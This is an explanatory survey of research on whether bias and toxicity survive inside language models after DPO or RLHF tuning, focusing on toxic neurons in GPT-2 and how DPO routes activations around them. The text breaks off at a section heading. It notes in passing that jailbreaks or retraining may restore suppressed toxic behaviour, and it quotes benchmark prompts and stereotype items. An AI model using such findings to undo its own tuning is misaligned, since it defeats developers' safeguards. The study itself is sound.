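# Do Bias and Toxicity Persist Inside Language Models After Preference Tuning?

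## Preference tuning and three accounts of what it does inside a model

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, note which one a person or another program preferred, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. One purpose is to reduce the insults, slurs and stereotypes that models pick up from the web text they first train on. Tuned models write less of this material, but researchers disagree about what changes inside them.

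In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, the prompt "You are such a piece of". The most likely next token was an expletive, and the model finished the insult. After they tuned the model on pairs of toxic and harmless text, it continued the same prompt with "work" and went on in the style of a fan letter. The expletive was still the third most likely token, behind "work" and "art".

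Nobody can tell from the text alone what tuning changed inside the model. The model may still contain what it needs to produce the insult, with a small adjustment that prevents it from doing so. Tuning may have erased the relevant parts. Or the model may now process the phrase differently from the start, in which case it is not clear what "still there" would mean. This matters in practice because anyone who can retrain a model, or who finds a prompt that gets around its tuning (a jailbreak), may be able to bring back whatever the tuning left in place.

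### How researchers score toxicity and stereotypes

In most of this research, a text counts as toxic when a classifier gives it a high score. The usual classifier is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, a test for language models based on this service. Because toxic sentences are rare in an ordinary sample, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale, 100,000 in all, from a corpus of English web text. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, about twelve tokens long on average, and had each model write 25 continuations per prompt. They scored every continuation and reported the worst score for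 each prompt, averaged over prompts, and the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations reached 0.5.

Studies of model internals tend to use a much smaller "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts, which Lee and colleagues describe as eliciting extremely toxic output. Scores on this subset measure how a model responds to provocation, so they don't indicate how often it would insult someone who made an ordinary request.

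Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues dispute this reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. They also object that the service scores text without its context and misses implicit hate speech. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier over the years without version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts with a later version for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun a Perspective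 measurement.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, instead used Detoxify, a family of open classifiers that Laura Hanu built at Unitary. Detoxify was trained on comments published by Jigsaw and labeled under nearly the same definition of toxicity, so it is not a very independent check on Perspective. According to the model card for one Detoxify model, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a comment containing swear words will probably be classified as toxic whatever its tone or intent. A lower score therefore mainly reflects fewer openly abusive words, and a model that had switched to politely worded contempt could get a low score from either classifier. The two classifiers also score the same model differently, so only before-and-after differences within one study are very informative. On the same 1,199 prompts, untuned GPT-2 medium gets 0.453 from Perspective in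 Lee and colleagues' measurements and 0.545 from Detoxify in Yang and colleagues'.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defines a stereotype as an over-generalised belief about a group of people. The belief need not be hostile, as in "Asians are good at math". Researchers test for stereotypes either explicitly or implicitly. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad set of trustworthiness tests for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tests for them explicitly. Each prompt contains a stereotyped statement and an instruction to add "I agree" or "I disagree" to the reply. Sixteen stereotypes in three wordings, applied to 24 groups, make 1,152 prompts. The score for a prompt is the share of 25 replies that agree with the statement, so 0 means that none did.

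An implicit test measures stereotyping through the model's choices, without stating the stereotype. StereoSet uses sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "soft" and "determined". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns the stereotyped option a higher probability, so 50 is neutral. A model that chose at random would also score 50, so Nadeem and colleagues separately check how often the model prefers a sensible option to an unrelated one.

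In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) wrote matched implicit and explicit prompts. In the implicit version, the model pairs "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver"; in the explicit version, it rates its agreement that black goes with revolver. By their definition, an unbiased model agrees about 0% of the time on the explicit version and makes the stereotyped pairing about 50% of the time on the implicit one. A model that had only learned to disagree with offensive sentences could pass the explicit test and fail the implicit one.

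### From base model to tuned model

A base model is pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train it on example answers until it replies like an assistant.

Preference tuning usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons of answers, then train the language model to write answers that get a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its loss makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. In both methods, people compare finished text, and their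 comparisons don't specify how the model should produce it. Many different internal changes could therefore lower the rate of insults.

The SFT stage complicates some comparisons. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, so the changes they measured come from DPO. Sun and colleagues compare the base version of Llama 3, Meta's open model family, with the assistant version that Meta released, which went through both SFT and preference tuning. Any effect they find comes from that later training as a whole and may not be due to preference tuning.

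### What there is to measure inside

All these models are transformers. For each input token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds to it. In GPT-2 medium, the vector is 1,024 numbers long and passes through 24 layers. After the last layer, the model compares the result with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the best matches become the most likely next tokens.

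Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Much of the argument about toxicity concerns the MLP block, whose output is a plain sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream as it enters the block, and each term $i$ is one neuron. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons per layer. The better $\mathbf{x}$ matches the key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$, the larger the neuron's activation $m_i$. The function $\sigma$ leaves positive matches largely intact and reduces most negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron adds its value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, scaled by $m_i$, to the residual stream. Key and value vectors are weights and stay the same for every prompt, while activations change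 from token to token.

An idle neuron in GPT-2 typically has a slightly negative activation, however, so it adds a small negative multiple of its value vector to the residual stream. Thousands of neurons doing this at once can shift the stream. Newer models such as Llama use a gated version of the block, which Yang and colleagues write as the same weighted sum with a different rule for $m_i$.

Because a value vector is in the same space as the vocabulary, researchers can compute which words it promotes. A toxic neuron is one whose value vector points along the toxicity direction and raises the probability of toxic words. The toxicity direction comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Lee and colleagues took 561,808 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, averaged GPT-2's last-layer residual stream over each comment's tokens, and fitted a vector that separates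 the two classes, holding out a tenth of the comments to check it. A property is decodable when a probe can identify it better than chance on held-out data, though the probe may rely on information that the model itself never uses.

To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene while it runs. In activation patching, they overwrite some activations with values from another run or another model and measure how the output changes. Yang and colleagues take a base model and set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. If this lowers toxicity a tenth as much as DPO does, those neurons account for about a tenth of DPO's effect. Sun and colleagues take the activations for "black" and "white" from a word-pairing prompt, insert them at a blank in a question about whether the blank refers to race or colour, and check which answer becomes more likely.

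Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting one from them. Lee and colleagues subtract a multiple of the toxicity direction from the last layer's residual stream. They choose the multiple so that the steered model predicts Wikipedia text about as well as the DPO-tuned model does, because subtracting too much would reduce toxicity by making the output incoherent.

### Suppression, removal and reorganisation

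Under suppression, tuning leaves the model's representation of toxicity and its ability to act on that representation intact, but stops toxic content from reaching the output. In the GPT-2 example, the neurons that promote the expletive would still promote it if activated, but either the prompt "You are such a piece of" would no longer activate them or other neurons would cancel their contribution.

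Under removal, tuning deletes the representation or the ability, so that restoring it takes as much training as learning it anew.

Reorganisation means that tuning changes what the activations encode. Suppose a tuned model, in a word-pairing task, encoded "black" as a colour where the base model had encoded it partly as a race. Tuning would have deleted nothing, since the model might still represent race well in a sentence plainly about race. There would also be no intact representation of race hidden behind a barrier in the word-pairing task.

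| Observation | Suppression predicts | Removal predicts | Reorganisation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Toxic neurons keep their value vectors; changes elsewhere keep them quiet or cancel them | Marked change in the weights that carried the behaviour | Change in the weights that build the representation, possibly small in each |
| Decodability | A probe from the base model still works on the tuned one | Even a newly trained probe does little better than chance, if the representation has gone | The old probe does worse; a newly trained one may work |
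| Causal interventions | Reactivating the old parts brings the behaviour back | Reactivating the old parts does nothing useful | The old direction has a weaker or different effect; a direction found in the tuned model may work |
| Relearning speed | Fast | As slow as learning anew | Depends on how much of the old encoding is reusable |
| Comparison with a model that never learned the behaviour | Clear differences in interventions and relearning | No reliable difference | Differences from that model and from the base model |

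The table has no row for the toxicity score because all three accounts predict that it falls. The five observations can support different accounts, even for the same model.

Comparing weights alone is a poor guide to what tuning changed. Shuffling the 4,096 neurons of an MLP layer, while keeping each key vector paired with its value vector, leaves the sum above exactly the same, although a position-by-position comparison would show large changes throughout the layer. Tiny changes in every layer can also add up to a large shift in the residual stream. Nearly identical weights are therefore consistent with both suppression and a reorganisation of what the later layers receive.

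Decodability is limited as evidence because a model can represent a concept without having the related ability. A model that has lost the ability to write insults may still need to recognise one in a user's message, and a probe would then work as well as before. The probe's success would support the claim that the representation survived, but it would leave open whether the model could still write insults.

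An intervention can create the behaviour it is meant to uncover. The last layer's residual stream is one step away from the output vocabulary, so pushing it hard enough towards swear words will make almost any model print them. Evidence for suppression is stronger when the intervention is small and works through the parts of the model that produced toxic text before tuning, and stronger still when the same intervention doesn't produce toxic text in a model that never had the behaviour.

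Relearning tests especially need a comparison with a model that never learned toxic behavior. A model that writes fluent English and has the words in its vocabulary might pick up insults from a few examples even if it had never produced one before. Removal means that relearning toxicity takes as long as learning it for the first time, so a relearning time is hard to interpret until somebody has measured how long first-time learning takes. The cleanest control would be a model of the same size, pretrained on text with no toxic material and then given the same further training. Building one is feasible for a model the size of GPT-2 but very expensive for a large one.

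More than one account can also apply to the same model. Tuning could suppress swearing while reorganising what the model encodes about race. It could also weaken a set of toxic neurons by half, in which case the model would relearn toxic behaviour faster than it would learn it from scratch, but more slowly than if the behaviour only had to be switched back on.

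## What the training objective predicts

The ideal solution to the preference tuning objective can be derived in a few lines of algebra. It gives the probability of every possible answer after tuning, but not the model's weights or activations. It can therefore support the suppression account only with further assumptions about how real training reaches this solution, or how far short of it training stops.

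### The optimum reweights the old distribution

RLHF starts from a model of how people compare answers. In the usual choice, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = s\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. With the fitted reward model as $r$, RLHF trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

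$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, or reference. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the tuned model $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence.

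To find the optimum for one prompt, set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the total to 1. The ideal tuned model multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends only on the reward.

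Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took this known result and turned it round, writing the reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, which is why DPO can do without a reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

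$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log s(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin $\Delta$ is zero when training starts and grows as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer.

Suppose a prompt has two toxic continuations whose rewards are both $4\beta$ lower than that of every other continuation. The optimal policy multiplies their original probabilities by $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$ and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1.

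| Continuation | Reference probability | After multiplying | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic A | 0.20 | 0.0037 | 0.0052 |
| Toxic B | 0.10 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |
| All others | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.9922 |

The total probability of toxic continuations falls from 0.30 to about 0.008, but A is still exactly twice as likely as B. A continuation with a finite reward has zero probability after tuning only if it had zero probability before. Multiplying the toxic probabilities by $e^4$ and rescaling would restore the original distribution, so the ideal tuned model's output probabilities fully preserve the information about which insults the base model favoured.

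The optimum preserves the old toxic distribution, but this is a weaker argument for suppression than it seems, because the objective gives very little reason to keep that information. In the example, the optimum improves the objective by $0.851\beta$ over the reference model. A model that deleted both toxic continuations would improve it by $0.843\beta$, or 99% as much. A model that kept the toxic total at 0.008 but made A and B equally likely would score only about $0.0005\beta$ below the optimum. If the old distribution survives in practice, it is probably mainly because training had no reason to change it.

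### Real training stops short

The example also understates how strongly the optimum usually suppresses toxic text. Lee et al. and Yang et al. both set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes a reward gap of $4\beta$ only 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means people prefer the harmless continuation 60% of the time. If they preferred it 98% of the time, the gap would be 4, or $40\beta$, and the toxic total at the optimum would be about $2\times10^{-18}$. A would still be twice as likely as B, but in practice the model would never produce either.

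In the data that Lee and colleagues used, the harmless continuation is always preferred. The loss therefore has no finite optimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows, and a model trained forever would push the probability of the rejected answers towards zero. Their tuned GPT-2 was far from this limit, since it still ranked the expletive third. The closed-form solution doesn't explain why so much toxicity remained. Part of the reason may be that their training pairs continue sentences from Wikipedia, and the loss doesn't directly constrain how the model answers a provocation it never saw in training.

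The rest has to do with how training winds down. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, s(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $s(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.018 once $\beta\Delta$ reaches 4, so pairs the model already ranks correctly soon have little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

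Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models the end of training with a tolerance $\tau$. Updates become negligible when the gradient with respect to the margin drops below $\tau$, which stands in for noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Training then stops at a margin of

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

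For smaller $\beta$ the gradient is below the tolerance from the start, and the model barely moves from the reference. In this account the final model depends on when the optimiser stops making progress as well as on the preferences. Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same runs that the formula describes, so the good match in shape is more a description of those runs than a test of the formula.

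### Why the weights move so little

Lee and colleagues found that nearly every part of GPT-2 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart from before tuning. They conjecture that the KL term is responsible, because it discourages each weight from shifting far. Yang and colleagues found the same for value vectors in four models and also call the KL term the likely cause. Neither group tested this by training without the KL term.

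The conjecture needs an extra step, because the KL divergence compares output probabilities, and weights can change a lot without affecting those. In DPO, the link between the reference model and the weights is weaker still. The reference model appears in the gradient above only in the factor $s(-\beta\Delta)$, a single number that scales the update for each pair without changing its direction. The reference can make training on a pair taper off sooner, but it never pulls a weight back towards its old value.

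A more mundane explanation for the small weight changes is the low learning rate. Lee and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-6}$ and four pairs per update, and stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,000 pairs, or roughly 1,500 updates. Their optimiser, RMSprop, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate whatever the loss. Even if all 1,500 steps went in the same direction, a typical weight would move by about 0.0015, and a value vector with 1,024 entries would move by about 0.05 in total. Its cosine similarity with the original could fall below 0.99 only if the vector were shorter than about 0.35, and GPT-2's value vectors are generally longer than that. At this learning rate and run length, almost any loss would probably have left the weights nearly unchanged.

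This arithmetic doesn't settle the matter for Yang and colleagues, who used a learning rate ten times higher and allowed up to five passes through 24,576 pairs, enough for much larger changes. They also added a separate KL penalty to the DPO loss, with a weight between 0.02 and 0.1 chosen for each model to keep its general language quality close to the original. Unlike the reference model inside the DPO loss, this penalty pushes the outputs back toward the original model's, and it may have kept the weights close too. But GPT-2's weights barely moved in either study, even though the loss Lee and colleagues write down has no such penalty.

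Lee and colleagues support their conjecture by contrasting DPO with the fine-tuning studied by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. That study fine-tuned small transformers without a KL term and found "wrappers", small localised changes on top of an ability that otherwise stayed in place. Lee and colleagues suggest that the absence of a KL term may have allowed drastic, local changes in late layers, whereas DPO spreads tiny changes across the whole network.

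In one experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count how often certain letters, including "a", occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that often contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get those strings right by counting "a" and adding one, and it largely did this when it had seen little counting of "b" in pretraining. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count "a", and a linear probe could still read that count from the activations.

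Fine-tuning without a KL term also left the old ability largely intact, so a KL term is not necessary for that result. At most, it might explain why DPO's changes are spread out instead of concentrated. Even that comparison is loose, because the two studies also differ in model, task, data and loss. Jain and colleagues' results again suggest that the learning rate matters. They fine-tuned at one-tenth and one-hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and the higher rate damaged the old ability more in some settings. In a transformer they built by hand to count "a", the attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was large and the shortcut was unavailable.

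An obvious test is to vary $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues did so on GPT-2 large, with values from 0.05 to 5, to compare how much reward DPO gained for a given KL divergence. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied $\beta$ on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that weakening the KL constraint generally improved the answers up to a point. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that runs with $\beta$ at 0.05 and 0.01 and an added control on answer length ended up further from the reference than a run at 0.5 whose answers were equally long. These studies measured outputs, so they don't test the conjecture about weights.

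Kruzhilov's sweep shows why varying $\beta$ alone would be a poor test anyway. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent, a fixed learning rate and four values of $\beta$. The KL divergence from the reference peaked at 0.83 per token for $\beta=0.002$ and was 0.54 for $\beta=0.01$. It was also small for the lowest values, where the usual reading of $\beta$ predicts the largest departure. This happens because the gradient has a factor of $\beta$ in front, and at the first step the measured gradients were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. Lowering $\beta$ therefore loosens the constraint but also shrinks the steps. Adaptive optimisers hide some of this, but a sweep at one learning rate still mixes the two effects.

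A better experiment would train the same GPT-2 with and without a separate KL penalty, at several learning rates, and compare the value vectors of runs that reach the same toxicity score. Until somebody does this, the learning rate and the short training run explain Lee and colleagues' small weight changes at least as well as the KL term does.

### Reversion to the pretraining distribution

A different theoretical argument predicts that tuned models will slip back towards their pretraining behaviour under further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, which is reasonable because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They consider a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a small one $D_2$ (tuning) and a still smaller one $D_3$ (whatever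 comes next), and ask how well the model compresses the first two as $D_3$ grows. Writing $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for their normalised measure of how badly it compresses each, they derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1, \quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1$$

$\Theta$ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the tuning data, further training degrades the fit to the tuning data on the order of a thousand times faster.

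The result depends on strong assumptions. Ji and colleagues model each dataset as a tree of binary tokens and assume that the language model captures the tree perfectly down to some depth and nothing below it. They also assume that the datasets have independent distributions, each with a heavy-tailed (Pareto) shape, and they name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

The assumption that seems hardest to accept is that the model compresses all the datasets jointly, weighting each by its size, so the order of training makes no difference. If that were true, tuning data a thousandth the size of the pretraining data would get about a thousandth of the weight, and the tuned model would behave almost exactly like its base. In practice, tuning comes last and has far more influence than its share of the text. A few thousand pairs were enough to more than halve GPT-2's toxicity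 score. DPO also isn't a compression objective, since it deliberately lowers the probability of some of its training text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theorem to explain why safety tuning is fragile, and its explanation depends on the same data-volume argument.

The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. In the first, Ji and colleagues took three successive checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning of Llama models. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and others large (0.1666 against 0.2346). A pull towards pretraining would produce this pattern, but so would earlier checkpoints writing more predictable answers, because any model has a lower loss when it trains on predictable text.

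In the second experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more examples in the first round started out better, but they declined faster in the second and ended up worse. A higher starting point could explain the faster decline, but not the worse final result. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data, as the theory predicts. But the second round trained the models directly on negative reviews or unsafe answers, so they could have learned to produce them without any tendency to revert. Further training on neutral text would separate reversion from ordinary learning much better.

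## Toxic neurons in GPT-2 before and after DPO

The training objective doesn't specify which weights produce insults, so finding them requires examining the model's internals. Lee and colleagues did this with GPT-2 medium. They concluded that DPO leaves the neurons that promote toxic words in place but shifts the model's activations so that those neurons mostly stop firing, which they call a bypass.

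Later papers often repeat the claim. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a reason alignment is easy to undo, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites it as a sign that alignment may leave the toxic capability partly intact. The first version of Lee and colleagues' paper (January 2024) covers only GPT-2. The conference version (July 2024) adds Meta's Llama 2, where the results differed.

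### Finding the toxic neurons

The search starts from the toxicity probe, which was trained on comments published by Jigsaw and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the comments were toxic, so this figure is hard to judge. If one in ten were toxic, a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would score 90%.

They then measured the cosine similarity between the probe and the value vector of each of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They kept the 128 value vectors closest to the probe, and other cut-offs gave similar results. They don't report how close these vectors are, though, so even the top 128 may not be very close to the probe.

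To see what a neuron does, they checked which words its value vector promotes. If $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the vector for word $w$ in the output vocabulary, then adding $m\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ changes the probability of $w$ like this:

$$p(w \mid \mathbf{x}+m\mathbf{v}) \;\propto\; \exp(\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\exp(m\,\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

If $\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is 2 and the neuron's activation $m$ is 1.5, the word's weight rises by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. If the activation is −0.1, the weight falls by about 18%. The formula treats the neuron's contribution as if it went straight to the output. This approximation is rougher for a neuron in layer 12 than for one in layer 19, because more layers process its contribution afterward.

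Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and neuron 668 in layer 13 promotes "losers" and "filthy". Others promote sexual terms or words of disapproval such as "disgrace" and "coward". These are a few of the 128, and the rest may be less clear-cut. When Yang and colleagues repeated the search with their own probe and had GPT-4o judge the words, only 59 value vectors in GPT-2 had a toxic word among their ten nearest tokens.

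Lee and colleagues also applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions that a set of vectors shares, to the 128 value vectors. The first direction corresponds to insults and swearing, the second to sex, and the third mostly to women's bodies. They attribute the gendered character of the third direction to the dataset and the model. That direction is the closest their results come to a stereotype about a group, so the study is mainly about abusive vocabulary.

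Uppaal and colleagues found similar directions in GPT-2 without a probe. They computed the differences between activations for matched toxic and harmless strings, then decomposed those differences. In layer 14, the two strongest directions corresponded to swear words and milder insults, and the next two to general topics such as politics. The toxic direction is therefore probably not an artifact of the Jigsaw comments.

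### Subtracting the direction from the untuned model

Before tuning the model, Lee and colleagues tested whether these vectors affect its output. They subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream at every token, then scored the continuations of the 1,199 challenge prompts. They also measured perplexity, the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text (lower is better), and F1, the overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real ones.

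| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Untuned, probe direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Untuned, first shared direction of the 128 vectors subtracted | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| Untuned, value vector of neuron 770 subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| After DPO, seven toxic key vectors scaled up tenfold | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 |
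| Untuned, the same seven key vectors scaled up tenfold | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Subtracting the probe direction achieves 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, with about the same increase in perplexity and no training. Subtracting neuron 770's value vector achieves 60%. This subtraction removes a fixed amount at every token whether or not the neuron fired, so it is not the same as switching the neuron off.

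The experiment shows that the direction is closely tied to toxic words at the output, and that a model can become much less toxic with its toxic neurons untouched. The neurons in layers 12 to 19 are computed before the subtraction, so their activations are unchanged up to the first changed word. A shift in the residual stream can lower toxicity without acting through the neurons, by moving the final vector away from the vectors for swear words.

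### Training pairs built with the probe

No person compared any answers for this study. Lee and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and used GPT-2's own most likely continuation as the preferred answer. For the rejected answer they used PPLM, a technique that steers a language model with a small classifier as it writes. PPLM aims for text $y$ with an attribute $a$ according to

$$p(y\mid a)\;\propto\; p(y)\,p(a\mid y)$$

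where $p(y)$ comes from the language model and $p(a\mid y)$ from the classifier. At each step it computes which change in the activations would make the classifier more confident, and shifts them that way. The classifier here was the toxicity probe.

The DPO dataset contained 24,576 preference pairs, but training used only about 6,000 of them, or about 6,700 according to the conference version. DPO reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

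Lee and colleagues used the same probe to produce the toxic text in the training data and to pick out the toxic neurons they examined afterwards. DPO trained GPT-2 to avoid what it writes when pushed along the probe direction and to prefer what it would have written without the push, so it is unsurprising that activations moved away from that direction. Human comparisons cover many other qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and this study doesn't show whether training on them would leave the same traces.

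### How the bypass works

Lee and colleagues first compared the weights before and after DPO. The key and value vectors of the toxic neurons had barely changed, like the rest of the network. The average norm difference was below $10^{-5}$, except in the final layer that converts the residual stream into words, where it was below $10^{-3}$.

If the toxic neurons still promote the same words, the tuned model must be using them less. To find where the swearing came from, Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts for which GPT-2's most likely next token was a particular expletive. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The expletive's probability rose most at MLP blocks, and it rose far less in the tuned model.

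They then measured how strongly the toxic neurons fired while the models generated 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts. The average activation of the five neurons they plotted dropped after DPO. A neuron's activation depends only on its key vector and the residual stream that reaches it. The key vectors had hardly changed, so the residual stream must have changed.

The difference between the two residual streams, just before the MLP block of a given layer, is what Lee and colleagues call the offset:

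$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{GPT2}}$$

A toxic neuron with key vector $\mathbf{k}$ fires when the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ lies in its activation region, the set of vectors for which $\sigma(\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x})$ is positive. DPO shifts the residual stream by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so the neuron receives $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{k}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ instead of $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. If $\mathbf{k}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is negative enough, the neuron stops firing.

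Suppose $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 1.2 for some provoking prompt. GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, gives an activation of 1.06, so the neuron adds 1.06 times its toxic value vector. If the offset contributes −1.5, the input becomes −0.3 and the activation −0.11. The neuron now slightly suppresses the words it used to promote, even though its key and value vectors have not changed.

Lee and colleagues show the shift at layer 19, which contains neuron 770. They plot the residual streams of both models on two axes, one of which is the average difference between the models, so some separation along that axis is guaranteed. The plot is more informative about how consistent the shift is from prompt to prompt and how much less neuron 770 fires. The tuned model's points lie consistently to one side, and fewer of them activate neuron 770 strongly. Layers 12, 13 and 18 look similar.

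The activation averages are also hard to interpret because the tuned model writes milder text, and a neuron that responds to abusive context will fire less when the text is less abusive. Part of the drop over those 20 tokens could therefore be a result of the lower toxicity rather than its cause. Comparing both models on identical text would separate the two. The five plotted neurons also don't seem typical. Yang and colleagues found that most of the 100 neurons closest to their probe had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO, though some of these may still fire in short bursts that an average hides.

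### Why the value vectors move the wrong way

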